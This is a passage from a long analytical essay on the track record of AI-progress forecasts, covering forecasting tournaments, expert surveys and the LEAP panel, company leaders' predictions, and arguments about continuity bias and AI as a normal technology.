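The format did not favour careful study either. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. At that pace, answering all 172 questions would take 258 hours. Participants also described hurried notes, slow replies and a loss of motivation. Because these complaints apply to both groups, they can explain why forecasts were shallow but not why the superforecasters did worse.

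The way the experts were selected may also have given them an advantage, because people who already expected rapid progress would have looked well informed when it came. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about advanced AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. In addition, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

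But the evidence for this explanation is mixed. The participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators, so greater worry did not reliably go with expecting much faster progress in the near future. The institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks.

Reasoning models also help explain the Olympiad result. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT and almost two years before o1, so forecasters had no scores from such models to extrapolate from. Even two years later, the improvement surprised many people. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the best score was 2 percent. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 had scored 24 percent, already above the median forecast for the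 end of 2025 that respondents had given before o3 was announced.

GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent on MMLU without reasoning training, so the development of reasoning models cannot explain the superforecasters' low expectations for the benchmark. Most of that gain came from making models larger, a method known in 2022.

### Metaculus's wider record

Metaculus did well in Steinhardt's second round, but its record on AI as a whole is less impressive. Open Philanthropy found that the Metaculus forecasts it had commissioned were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall, but when a result fell below the median forecast, it usually fell below the 10th percentile as well.

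None of the largest errors looked like a near miss caused by a paper published just before the deadline, as Minerva was. Accuracy did not depend on how far ahead people were forecasting or on how many took part. More accurate forecasts would probably have required better information rather than more people, since between 25 and 100 people had already answered each question.

Forecasts on an earlier set of questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, scored better. Thirty-four of these questions had resolved by 2023, and the average logarithmic score on the numerical ones was 1.766, compared with 0.701 in the commissioned set. The participants were a mix of Metaculus's best forecasters and AI safety specialists. Their forecasts again showed no sign of bias in either direction, although there were too few questions to examine benchmarks separately. A July 2021 review of 64 AI questions found weak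 evidence that Metaculus users expected too much progress.

Most of these questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT. Metaculus's good results on MATH and MMLU in 2023 are therefore not typical of its AI forecasts.

### Whether extending the trends would have worked

In 2021, when the best published MATH score was 6.9 percent, a forecaster with only the MATH scores could not have predicted that Minerva would reach 50.3 percent the next year. In 2022, a forecaster who expected the same 43.4-point gain again would have predicted 93.7 percent for June 2023, more than 24 points above the actual result.

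Percentages cannot rise above 100, so analysts often extend the logarithm of the odds, ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)), where *x* is the score as a fraction. For MATH, the log odds rose from −2.60 to 0.01. Another rise of the same size gives 2.63, or a score of about 93 percent. This better method still gives nearly the same wrong answer as extending the percentages directly, because two points are not enough to establish a trend. Steinhardt did better by combining the trend with a list of specific improvements that researchers could make.

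Trends in computing were more useful. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, combined forecasts of hardware prices, efficiency and spending to estimate when developers could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to the Industrial Revolution. By 2023 her forecast for the price of computing was closer than the superforecasters', though both were wrong. The actual price was outside the superforecasters' 90 percent interval.

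Such differences add up over decades. Cotra's median for transformative AI was 2050 in her 2020 report and 2040 after she revised it in 2022. Her model gives about 2090 with the superforecasters' median figures for prices, efficiency and spending, mostly because they expected slower price declines and slower spending growth than she did.

When asked directly, the superforecasters were more cautious still, putting the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75 percent, whereas her model gives about 35 percent with their own figures. They may have had good reasons to distrust the model, and the question they answered used a demanding definition, a year in which the world economy was at least 15 percent larger than in any earlier year. But the gap suggests that their scepticism came from more than their forecasts of computing trends.

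A newer model from Epoch AI also starts from historical trends, but estimates the computing power required from how language models improve as they grow. Its default settings give a 70 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median of 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. It is too early to check that date. Trend extrapolation can also exaggerate progress, and Metaculus users overestimated growth in several measures of computing power, including hardware performance per dollar.

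No contest assigned some participants to extend trends and others to use their judgment, so the two approaches can only be compared indirectly. The results favour forecasters who followed spending and model size closely over those who assumed stability, but they do not support mechanically extending the trend in every benchmark score. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts 9 percent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that general AI exists.

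## Forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 and how they are faring

Forecasting in the 2022 tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out. By late 2024, AI forecasters had watched language models improve for two years, so forecasts from that time can show whether people still underestimated progress.

### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments to general readers, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and received 421 usable responses. Five questions asked for the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2025. Epoch AI published the results:

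| Benchmark | Tasks | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2 percent | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5 percent | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 35 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
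| SWE-Bench Verified | Faults in real software | 55 percent | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |

On RE-Bench, 0 stands for the code that a system starts with and 1 for the level that human experts reached.

The respondents expected large gains. Even on Cybench, where they did worst, the median forecast was a gain of 27 points, and AI systems gained 47. On SWE-Bench Verified, the median forecast was a gain of 33 points, and the actual gain was 26. Two forecasts were close, two were too low and one was too high.

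The FrontierMath forecast was less accurate than it looks, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it, and these errors offset each other in the combined figure of 40 percent.

Poor information probably explains part of the error on Cybench. AI Digest told respondents that the best score was 35 percent, but a US government institute had already measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1, as *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* acknowledges. Some respondents also thought that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

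Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks combined, 81 percent of these ranges contained the result, so they were almost perfectly calibrated, although fewer than four in ten answers included a range.

Respondents did worse on questions about the wider world. Their median forecast for the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. Even from that higher figure, the two- to threefold yearly growth that many respondents were extrapolating would have given at most $19.2 billion. Revenue grew by a factor of 4.8, faster than the steep exponential trend they had assumed.

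However, the median respondent overestimated public concern, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6 percent did.

AI Digest recruited these forecasters mainly through its newsletter and the social network X. Almost three-quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, whereas the researchers in Grace's 2023 survey had given 2047. The results show that people who already expected rapid progress could forecast a year of it without much bias, but they do not show that officials or senior researchers could. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was not statistically significant.

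### Biological risk

AI Digest also asked its survey respondents whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously and 30 percent for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, so the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about what a forecaster would get by always answering 50 percent. The weapons outcome is debatable, because OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025 and AI Digest at first planned to leave that question unresolved.

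Specialists underestimated AI progress by a wider margin. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when a language model would match the best team of human virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected this after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test on existing models and found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched the team.

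This error matters more than a wrong guess about a mathematics score. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent once a model could do this. By the experts' own estimates, the risk was therefore five times what they had supposed. However, a written test cannot establish that a model could guide a novice through real laboratory work, so the result disproves the forecast about the test without confirming the risk estimate.

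### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a larger project in June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to the same people about once a month. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, about three times as long as Grace's respondents, and explained their answers in writing. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

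Forecasters still tended to underestimate benchmark scores in 2025. That summer, the median LEAP expert expected the best FrontierMath score at the end of the year to be 31 percent, but it was 40.7 percent. AI Digest's respondents had come closer about half a year earlier. Still, the typical LEAP expert gave a one-in-four chance of a score above 41.3 percent, so the result was within the range they considered plausible.

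The experts missed by more on a set of hard programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts surveyed in late 2025 expected a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out below the article that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two.

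In spring 2026 LEAP asked experts about a stricter version of the time horizon, which requires the AI system to succeed 80 percent of the time. The best published figure was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

All three errors are in the direction of continuity bias, though steady improvement in reasoning models lies behind each of them. LEAP's forecasts about deployment may turn out differently. Self-driving cars provided 0.27 percent of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, and the median expert expected 7.3 percent in 2027. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who works on LEAP, expected 2.2 percent. He explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through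 His AI Progress Forecasts* that he simply assumed the share would double every year:

0.27 × 2³ ≈ 2.2 percent in 2027, and 0.27 × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3 percent in 2030.

The experts thus predicted that growth would outpace an already exponential trend. Mayland thinks they paid too little attention to regulation and manufacturing, the kind of obstacle that forecasters in the 2010s also underrated.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

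In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September of that year LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, another. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' medians as 10 percent by the end of 2027, 20 percent by the end of 2030 and 60 percent by the end of 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

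AI played a decisive part in solving two of the problems within 15 months. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down because a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time. An internal system produced the proof, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company had set the system to work on all six open problems a week earlier, and one of its researchers said, "We didn't expect it to solve any" (The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026)).

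On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

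If a published and checked proof counts as a solution, all three of LEAP's forecasts can be scored now:

| | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' median | 10 percent | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| Brier score | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Mayland | 2 percent | 40 percent | 80 percent |
| Brier score | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The official scores may be very different because LEAP's question depends on reports by the Clay Mathematics Institute. The institute's prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Mayland chose 2 percent because he had read these rules. No proof from September 2026 can meet the rules before September 2028, so if LEAP waits for the prize, the answer for 2027 will be "no" and the experts' 10 percent will score an excellent 0.01.

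But LEAP's wording requires only a credible report by the institute that somebody has found a solution, which it could make without awarding a prize. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute has called the proof historic while insisting that mathematicians must also understand it. LEAP's organisers will have to decide whether that is enough for a "yes".

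The rules make the earlier dates a poor test of continuity bias, since a panelist could have expected a proof in 2026 and still answered 2 percent for 2027. The 2040 forecast is a better test because it left plenty of time for the formalities. The median expert's answer for 2040 was on the right side of 50 percent, but a quarter of the experts gave 30 percent or less, and a tenth gave 10 percent or less.

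Their written reasons can be judged without waiting for the institute. One specialist thought that current AI could not do this kind of creative mathematics "at all". Others believed that it would take an entirely new type of system, or argued that olympiad problems, which can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, were no guide to problems that can take a whole career. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute considered AI very far from contributing anything serious. These arguments relied on what AI could do in 2025, and they failed in little more than a year.

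Forecasters were still cautious shortly before the first proof. Metaculus (2024) asked when an AI system working independently would solve one of the problems and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 the median forecast was December 2035, although only 17 people had taken part.

### What LEAP expected in 2026, and how its results are reported

The LEAP survey of April and May 2026 defined general AI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

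Those dates assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance by 2050, so the overall chance by then is about 40 percent. The experts' conditional chance rises to 75 percent in 2065, so by the same rough calculation the overall chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s.

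An earlier LEAP result was open to a similar misreading. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but the experts were estimating what percentage of panelists would choose that description in 2030. An expert could answer 23 percent while being certain that most panelists would choose a different description.

Another disputed summary came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which wrote in February 2026 that superforecasters were the "most bullish" group about automated forecasting, because they expected AI to beat their score on the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, says the summary omitted reservations included in the full report. Many forecasters doubted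 that the milestone would mean much. The human score was set in 2024 on different questions, and many questions on weather, sport and finance favour a machine with access to data. New systems are also tested every two weeks, so one may eventually win by chance.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its complaint is fair. It affects how readers should interpret the 2028 date, though not the date itself, since a superforecaster can expect AI to pass a test soon because the test is easy.

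### Predictions by company leaders

Heads of AI companies have mostly predicted faster progress than LEAP's experts. Murphy and colleagues collected several dated statements by these company heads, and LEAP's report on the Millennium Prize question also includes a remark by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

| Forecaster | Made | Prediction | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
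| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI probably more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2025 | A Millennium Prize problem solved with mathematicians | About mid-2026 | OpenAI solved one in September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
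| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | General AI during President Trump's second term | January 2029 | Not yet due |
| Dario Amodei | May 2025 | US unemployment of 10 to 20 percent | 2026 to 2030 | Not yet due |
| Demis Hassabis | August 2025 | General AI, in roughly five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Not yet due |

Musk's forecast clearly failed. Four months after his deadline, the best system METR had measured could reliably complete only software tasks that take a skilled person up to an hour and a half, while many people can manage a project that lasts weeks.

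Amodei was also too early about programming. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. One LEAP panelist later called the forecast "a fantastic dud".

Hassabis came closest. Press reports identified the problem he meant as Navier–Stokes, and a rival company produced the proof about two months after the latest date he gave. Mayland had treated Hassabis's remark as the most important evidence for his own forecast, which is why he gave 40 percent for 2030, twice the experts' figure. Other panelists dismissed the remark as a corporate pronouncement. Company leaders have reason to exaggerate because they need to raise money, but they also know about work that outsiders cannot see, and a forecaster who ignores everything they say loses that information.

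### The AI Futures Project changes its mind twice

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027 and then rapidly accelerates research. *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would score 85 percent on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of that year was 80.9 percent. The group later graded its predictions for 2025 and judged that measurable progress had run at roughly two-thirds of the scenario's pace.

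By then the group had moved its dates later. In December 2025 it released a new model that put the full automation of programming several years later than its earlier model had, mainly because the group expected less help from AI systems that could automate only part of the work.

In 2026 the group moved its dates earlier. Before November, the member with the earliest forecast gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, all the authors thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They put the chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

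These revisions do not follow Platt's law. The group moved its dates later when progress was slower than it expected and earlier when it saw signs of acceleration. The dates moved by several years in both directions within twelve months, which also shows how weakly the evidence constrains them. The latest move rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. That speedup will bring the date forward only if the laboratory's researchers do not run into problems that extra speed cannot solve.

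## Whether forecasts of continuity are right on average

Forecasters erred in both directions in the seven cases. They usually expected too little of language models and too much of cars and medical software. The table lists the main forecasts from each case.

| Case | Forecast | Made | Outcome by December 2026 | Change expected | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | General AI "very unlikely" within 20 years | 2016 | Not yet due, but the argument that each task needs its own method failed for language by 2020 | Too little in the argument; date open | Capability |
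| US government | Policy holds back self-driving cars more than technology does | January 2017 | Technical problems lasted for years | Too much | Capability |
| National strategies | A talk with the best chatbot proves general AI is far away (France) | March 2018 | ChatGPT undid the argument in November 2022 | Too little | Capability |
| National strategies | Target of 400 billion RMB for China's core AI industry in 2025 | July 2017 | 508 billion RMB in 2022 | Too little | Deployment |
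| Self-driving cars | Complete autonomy in about two years (Musk) | December 2015 | Not reached | Too much | Capability |
| Self-driving cars | Driverless taxis in high volume by 2021 (Ford) | August 2016 | Ford gave up in 2022; rival services spread from about 2024 | Too much | Deployment |
| Medicine | Software better than radiologists in five or ten years | 2016 | True for some findings only | Too much | Capability |
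| Medicine | No need to train more radiologists | 2016 | About 10 percent more radiologists | Too much | Deployment |
| Medicine | Watson products for doctors within two years | 2011 | Never good enough at choosing cancer treatments | Too much | Capability |
| Researcher surveys | Dates for 32 milestones | 2016 | Language and mathematics early, games and laundry late | Both | Capability |
| Researcher surveys | New dates for the same milestones | 2022 | Nine early by 2023, when none could yet be late | Too little so far | Capability |
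| Forecasting contests | 12.7 percent on MATH by June 2022 | 2021 | 50.3 percent | Too little | Capability |
| Forecasting contests | Olympiad gold in 2035 (superforecasters) | 2022 | July 2025 | Too little | Capability |
| Recent forecasts | Scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | Two close, two higher, one lower | Slightly too little | Capability |
| Recent forecasts | $16 billion in yearly revenue for three AI companies | Winter 2024–25 | $30.4 billion | Too little | Deployment |
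| Recent forecasts | AI more intelligent than any person by the end of 2025 (Musk) | December 2024 | Not reached | Too much | Capability |

These are prominent forecasts, not a random sample, so the number of rows in each direction is not an error rate.

### Text and mathematics early, cars and hospitals late

The errors vary roughly by subject. Since the transformer appeared in 2017, AI has mostly mastered text and mathematics sooner than forecasters expected, while robots, cars and changes to professions have mostly come later. Whether a forecast concerned capability or deployment matters less. Musk and IBM overestimated what their systems could do, while the Chinese and American revenue figures, which concern deployment, were too low.

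Several other results do not fit the pattern. Watson worked with text, and so did the early translation programs whose promoters were decades too optimistic. Telephone banking, one of the milestones on the 2016 list, was still overdue in 2023, and Amodei's forecast of when AI would write 90 percent of code was much too early. Milestones in StarCraft and Atari games were also late, though these games are neither text nor physical work. The clearest exception among physical technologies is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which is outside AI. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times eight years later. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) admits he did not foresee this growth of 38 percent a year.

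The pattern resembles Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) makes the weaker claim that a task's difficulty for people is a poor predictor of its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they did not match people at finding every cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

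Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers focus on tasks that people find easy and machines cannot yet do, such as playing football, and tasks that are hard for people but easy for machines, such as searching the web. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. A sample without these tasks will make human and machine difficulty look like opposites. Image recognition was a standard example of a hard problem for machines until the deep learning breakthrough of about 2012.

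Narayanan concludes that Moravec's paradox has no predictive power, but the researchers whom Grace surveyed in 2016 would have made better forecasts if they had applied it. They expected AI to fold laundry about thirty years before it matched the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition. AI had not met the laundry milestone by mid-2023, and it reached the Putnam standard in November 2025, so laundry came first by at most two and a half years, if it came first at all.

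Narayanan suggests that a lack of ways to check answers may limit machine reasoning. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. This would explain the early results in mathematics and programming. It also fits Watson, which had no answer key for cancer treatment. It does not explain StarCraft and Atari, which keep score automatically. Lack of commercial interest is a more likely reason for those games.

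### The case for expecting continuity

The tasks that researchers ignore give a good reason to expect continuity. Narayanan lists identifying hit songs, predicting stock prices and reading undeciphered scripts as problems on which AI has made essentially no progress. A no-change forecast would have been right about all of them, but organisers of surveys and contests seldom ask about such tasks. They choose questions on which progress seems possible, so their results understate how often forecasts of continuity are right across all tasks.

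Betts argued that in intelligence analysis, normal theory, an expert's knowledge of how a country usually behaves, is right most of the time but fails in the rare case that matters. An analyst cannot fix this simply by predicting more surprises, because most of the extra warnings would be false. Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of central intelligence, reviewed the record of US intelligence and found that analysts had called events correctly about three times in four, according to War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy. War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, adds that intelligence successes far outnumber failures but attract less attention.

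People who predicted great changes in AI have a poor record. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh reviewed 95 predictions, in a study the White House council cited, and found that more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Anyone who said between 1950 and 2005 that human-level AI would not arrive within 20 years was right. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, quoted in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, recalls that people around him have been saying since 2017 that general AI is two years away.

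Sarma and colleagues report that the review found experts' forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". This gives sceptics less support than they might hope, because it is a reason to distrust all confident dates, including distant ones. If general AI arrives in 2032, the people who said "20 years" in 2012 will have been right, though perhaps only by luck.

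Forecasts of continuity also did well during the AI winters, at least for a while. In 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to cut funding for AI research, and American funders cut theirs at about the same time. A second boom, in expert systems that applied rules collected from human specialists, collapsed in the late 1980s. Investors who had expected either boom to continue lost money.

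But research continued through both winters. Narayanan points out that scientists had established most of the ideas behind deep learning by the 1980s. A forecaster who said in 1988 that neural networks would remain a minor technology would have been right for more than twenty years, then badly wrong from 2012.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, published predictions about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. Each says that something will happen by a certain year, no earlier than a certain year, or not in his lifetime. In January 2026 he judged that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, although he thinks many readers in 2018 considered him very pessimistic. He had hoped, for example, that laboratories would by then have shown a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house.

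Most of his predictions take the form "no earlier than", so they fail only if the event comes early. "No earlier than 2028" will count as correct even if the event happens in 2070. A long run of successes is therefore evidence against rapid change, but it does not show that the dates were accurate.

In mid-2026 Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, declared seven more predictions correct before their dates had passed. One was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. He expected Waymo to double its service to ten cities in 2026 and did not see how it could then grow fivefold in a year. Waymo reached 15 cities by the end of October. It would need another 35 in fourteen months to prove him wrong, so he is probably right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

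Brooks also scores his own predictions, which matters where definitions are loose. He had predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of destinations before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo seems to offer such a service. Brooks objects that its staff can guide the cars remotely, and that companies had promised cars that would drive themselves. An outside scorer could fairly call this prediction too pessimistic. Brooks relaxed the same standard for the 50-city prediction, but this did not change the result.

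He answers "No and yes" to whether he foresaw language models. He had predicted that people would agree between 2023 and 2027 on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, and that somebody had already published papers on it. The dates fit ChatGPT and the transformer well, but language models are themselves deep learning, so they do not fulfil the prediction if it is read literally.

*Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an August 2026 essay by Brooks, attributes bad forecasts to confusing four time scales. Brooks estimates that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to mature, while hype can spread within months. He estimates that software typically takes twenty years or more to reach full scale, that hardware takes longer, and that a technology needs over fifty years of wide use to reshape the economy. When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting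 shorter, Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake. ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months suggest that initial adoption, at least, has become much faster. His scorecard of forecasts mostly covers cars, robots and rockets, so it is much better evidence about physical technology than about text or mathematics.

### AI as a normal technology

The fullest recent defence of continuity is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They do not expect AI's effects to be small, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. But they argue that inventing new methods, developing products and adopting those products each have their own speed limit, so they expect economic and social transformation to take decades, even with AI far more advanced than in 2025.

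The main evidence for this view is historical. Electric power took about 40 years to replace steam in factories because owners had to build the supporting infrastructure. Sarma and colleagues cite a study that found minimal effects from AI on the Danish labour market up to early 2024. They also give the reply that even technologies that go on to transform an economy have historically started slowly. Slow adoption in the first few years is therefore compatible with both views.

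Narayanan and Kapoor have since made clearer what would change their minds. In a July speech, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think people and organisations will hold back social change more than technical limits will.

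The same essay describes a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended tasks. In an evaluation by Narayanan and Kapoor, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents. A list of their essays describes the evaluation as early evidence from two case studies, and they plan to repeat it with newer models.

Except on revenue, the seven cases mostly support the claim about slow adoption. Surprises on benchmarks do not refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor did not predict that capabilities would stand still. But the phrase "unless and until" leaves out Betts's rare case, in which normal theory fails. The original essay gives no probabilities, so even a reader who accepts the whole argument does not know how likely that case is.

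### The hype cycle

In 1995 the consultancy Gartner introduced its "hype cycle", a curve on which expectations for a new technology rise to a peak, fall into a trough and then climb to a plateau of steady use. The curve is a popular compromise between enthusiasts and sceptics because it implies that each group is right at a different stage. If most technologies followed the curve, a forecaster could discount the excitement at the peak and count on a recovery.

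Few technologies follow Gartner's hype cycle. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's old charts, which had featured more than 200 technologies, and found that only a handful had moved along the curve even roughly as predicted. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of technologies complete the cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the "trough of disillusionment" never recover. The curve also has no fixed timescale, so its supporters can nearly always say that a recovery is still to come.

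Of the technologies in the seven cases, self-driving cars fit the pattern best, with a peak around 2016, a trough when Ford and General Motors gave up, and growth since. Watson fell and did not recover. Language models briefly disappointed people after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned readers not to mistake that disappointment for evidence of their thesis. The three AI companies' combined revenue still nearly quintupled that year, so expectations and use can evidently move in opposite directions.

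### Why the average can mislead

How often forecasts of continuity are right depends on the reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Someone who predicted every year from 1956 to 2025 that general AI would not arrive in the next twelve months was right 70 times out of 70, but predicting each year that the best score on a new benchmark would not change would usually have been wrong. The 2016 survey looks balanced only if a scorer combines its forecasts about language with those about games and robots. The no-change rule did well in the 2022 tournament partly because many questions concerned unlikely events. Kerr's "three times in four" also depends on which judgments are counted, and nobody has a complete list of the judgments that analysts made.

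A high success rate can also hide the largest failures. In an old story, a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 denied every prediction of war. He boasted that he "was only wrong twice", but he had missed both world wars.

The forecaster who is right most often can have a larger total error than one who is right less often. Suppose a benchmark score stays level in nine years out of ten and jumps by 50 points in the other, a little more than the score on MATH rose between August 2021 and June 2022. Each year, three people forecast the next year's change from the latest score. The first always predicts no change. The second always predicts a gain of 5 points, the long-run average. The third follows the research closely and predicts a gain of 40 points in the year of the jump, gains of 15 points in two of the level years, and no change in the other seven.

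| Forecaster | Years exactly right | Total error | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9 | 50 | 50² = 2,500 |
| Gain of 5 every year | 0 | 9 × 5 + 45 = 90 | 9 × 5² + 45² = 2,250 |
| Follows the research | 7 | 10 + 2 × 15 = 40 | 10² + 2 × 15² = 550 |

The forecaster who always predicts no change is right nine times in ten but has a larger total error than the one who follows the research. Predicting a little growth every year gives the largest total error of the three. It does better than predicting no change only when the errors are squared, which gives large misses more weight. Whether large misses deserve that extra weight depends on their consequences.

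The no-change forecaster also benefits from making a new forecast each year. If the forecaster had made a single no-change forecast for the whole decade and the jump came in year 4, it would have been right for three years and wrong by 50 points for the other seven. Forecasts in government reports often cover several years in this way.

Forecasts can also affect the outcome. If analysts warn of an attack and the enemy calls it off because surprise is lost, the warning looks like a false alarm. With AI, forecasts may instead help bring about the progress they predict. Sarma and colleagues observe that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which can speed up progress. Their example is Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a chip, which became a target that companies planned around.

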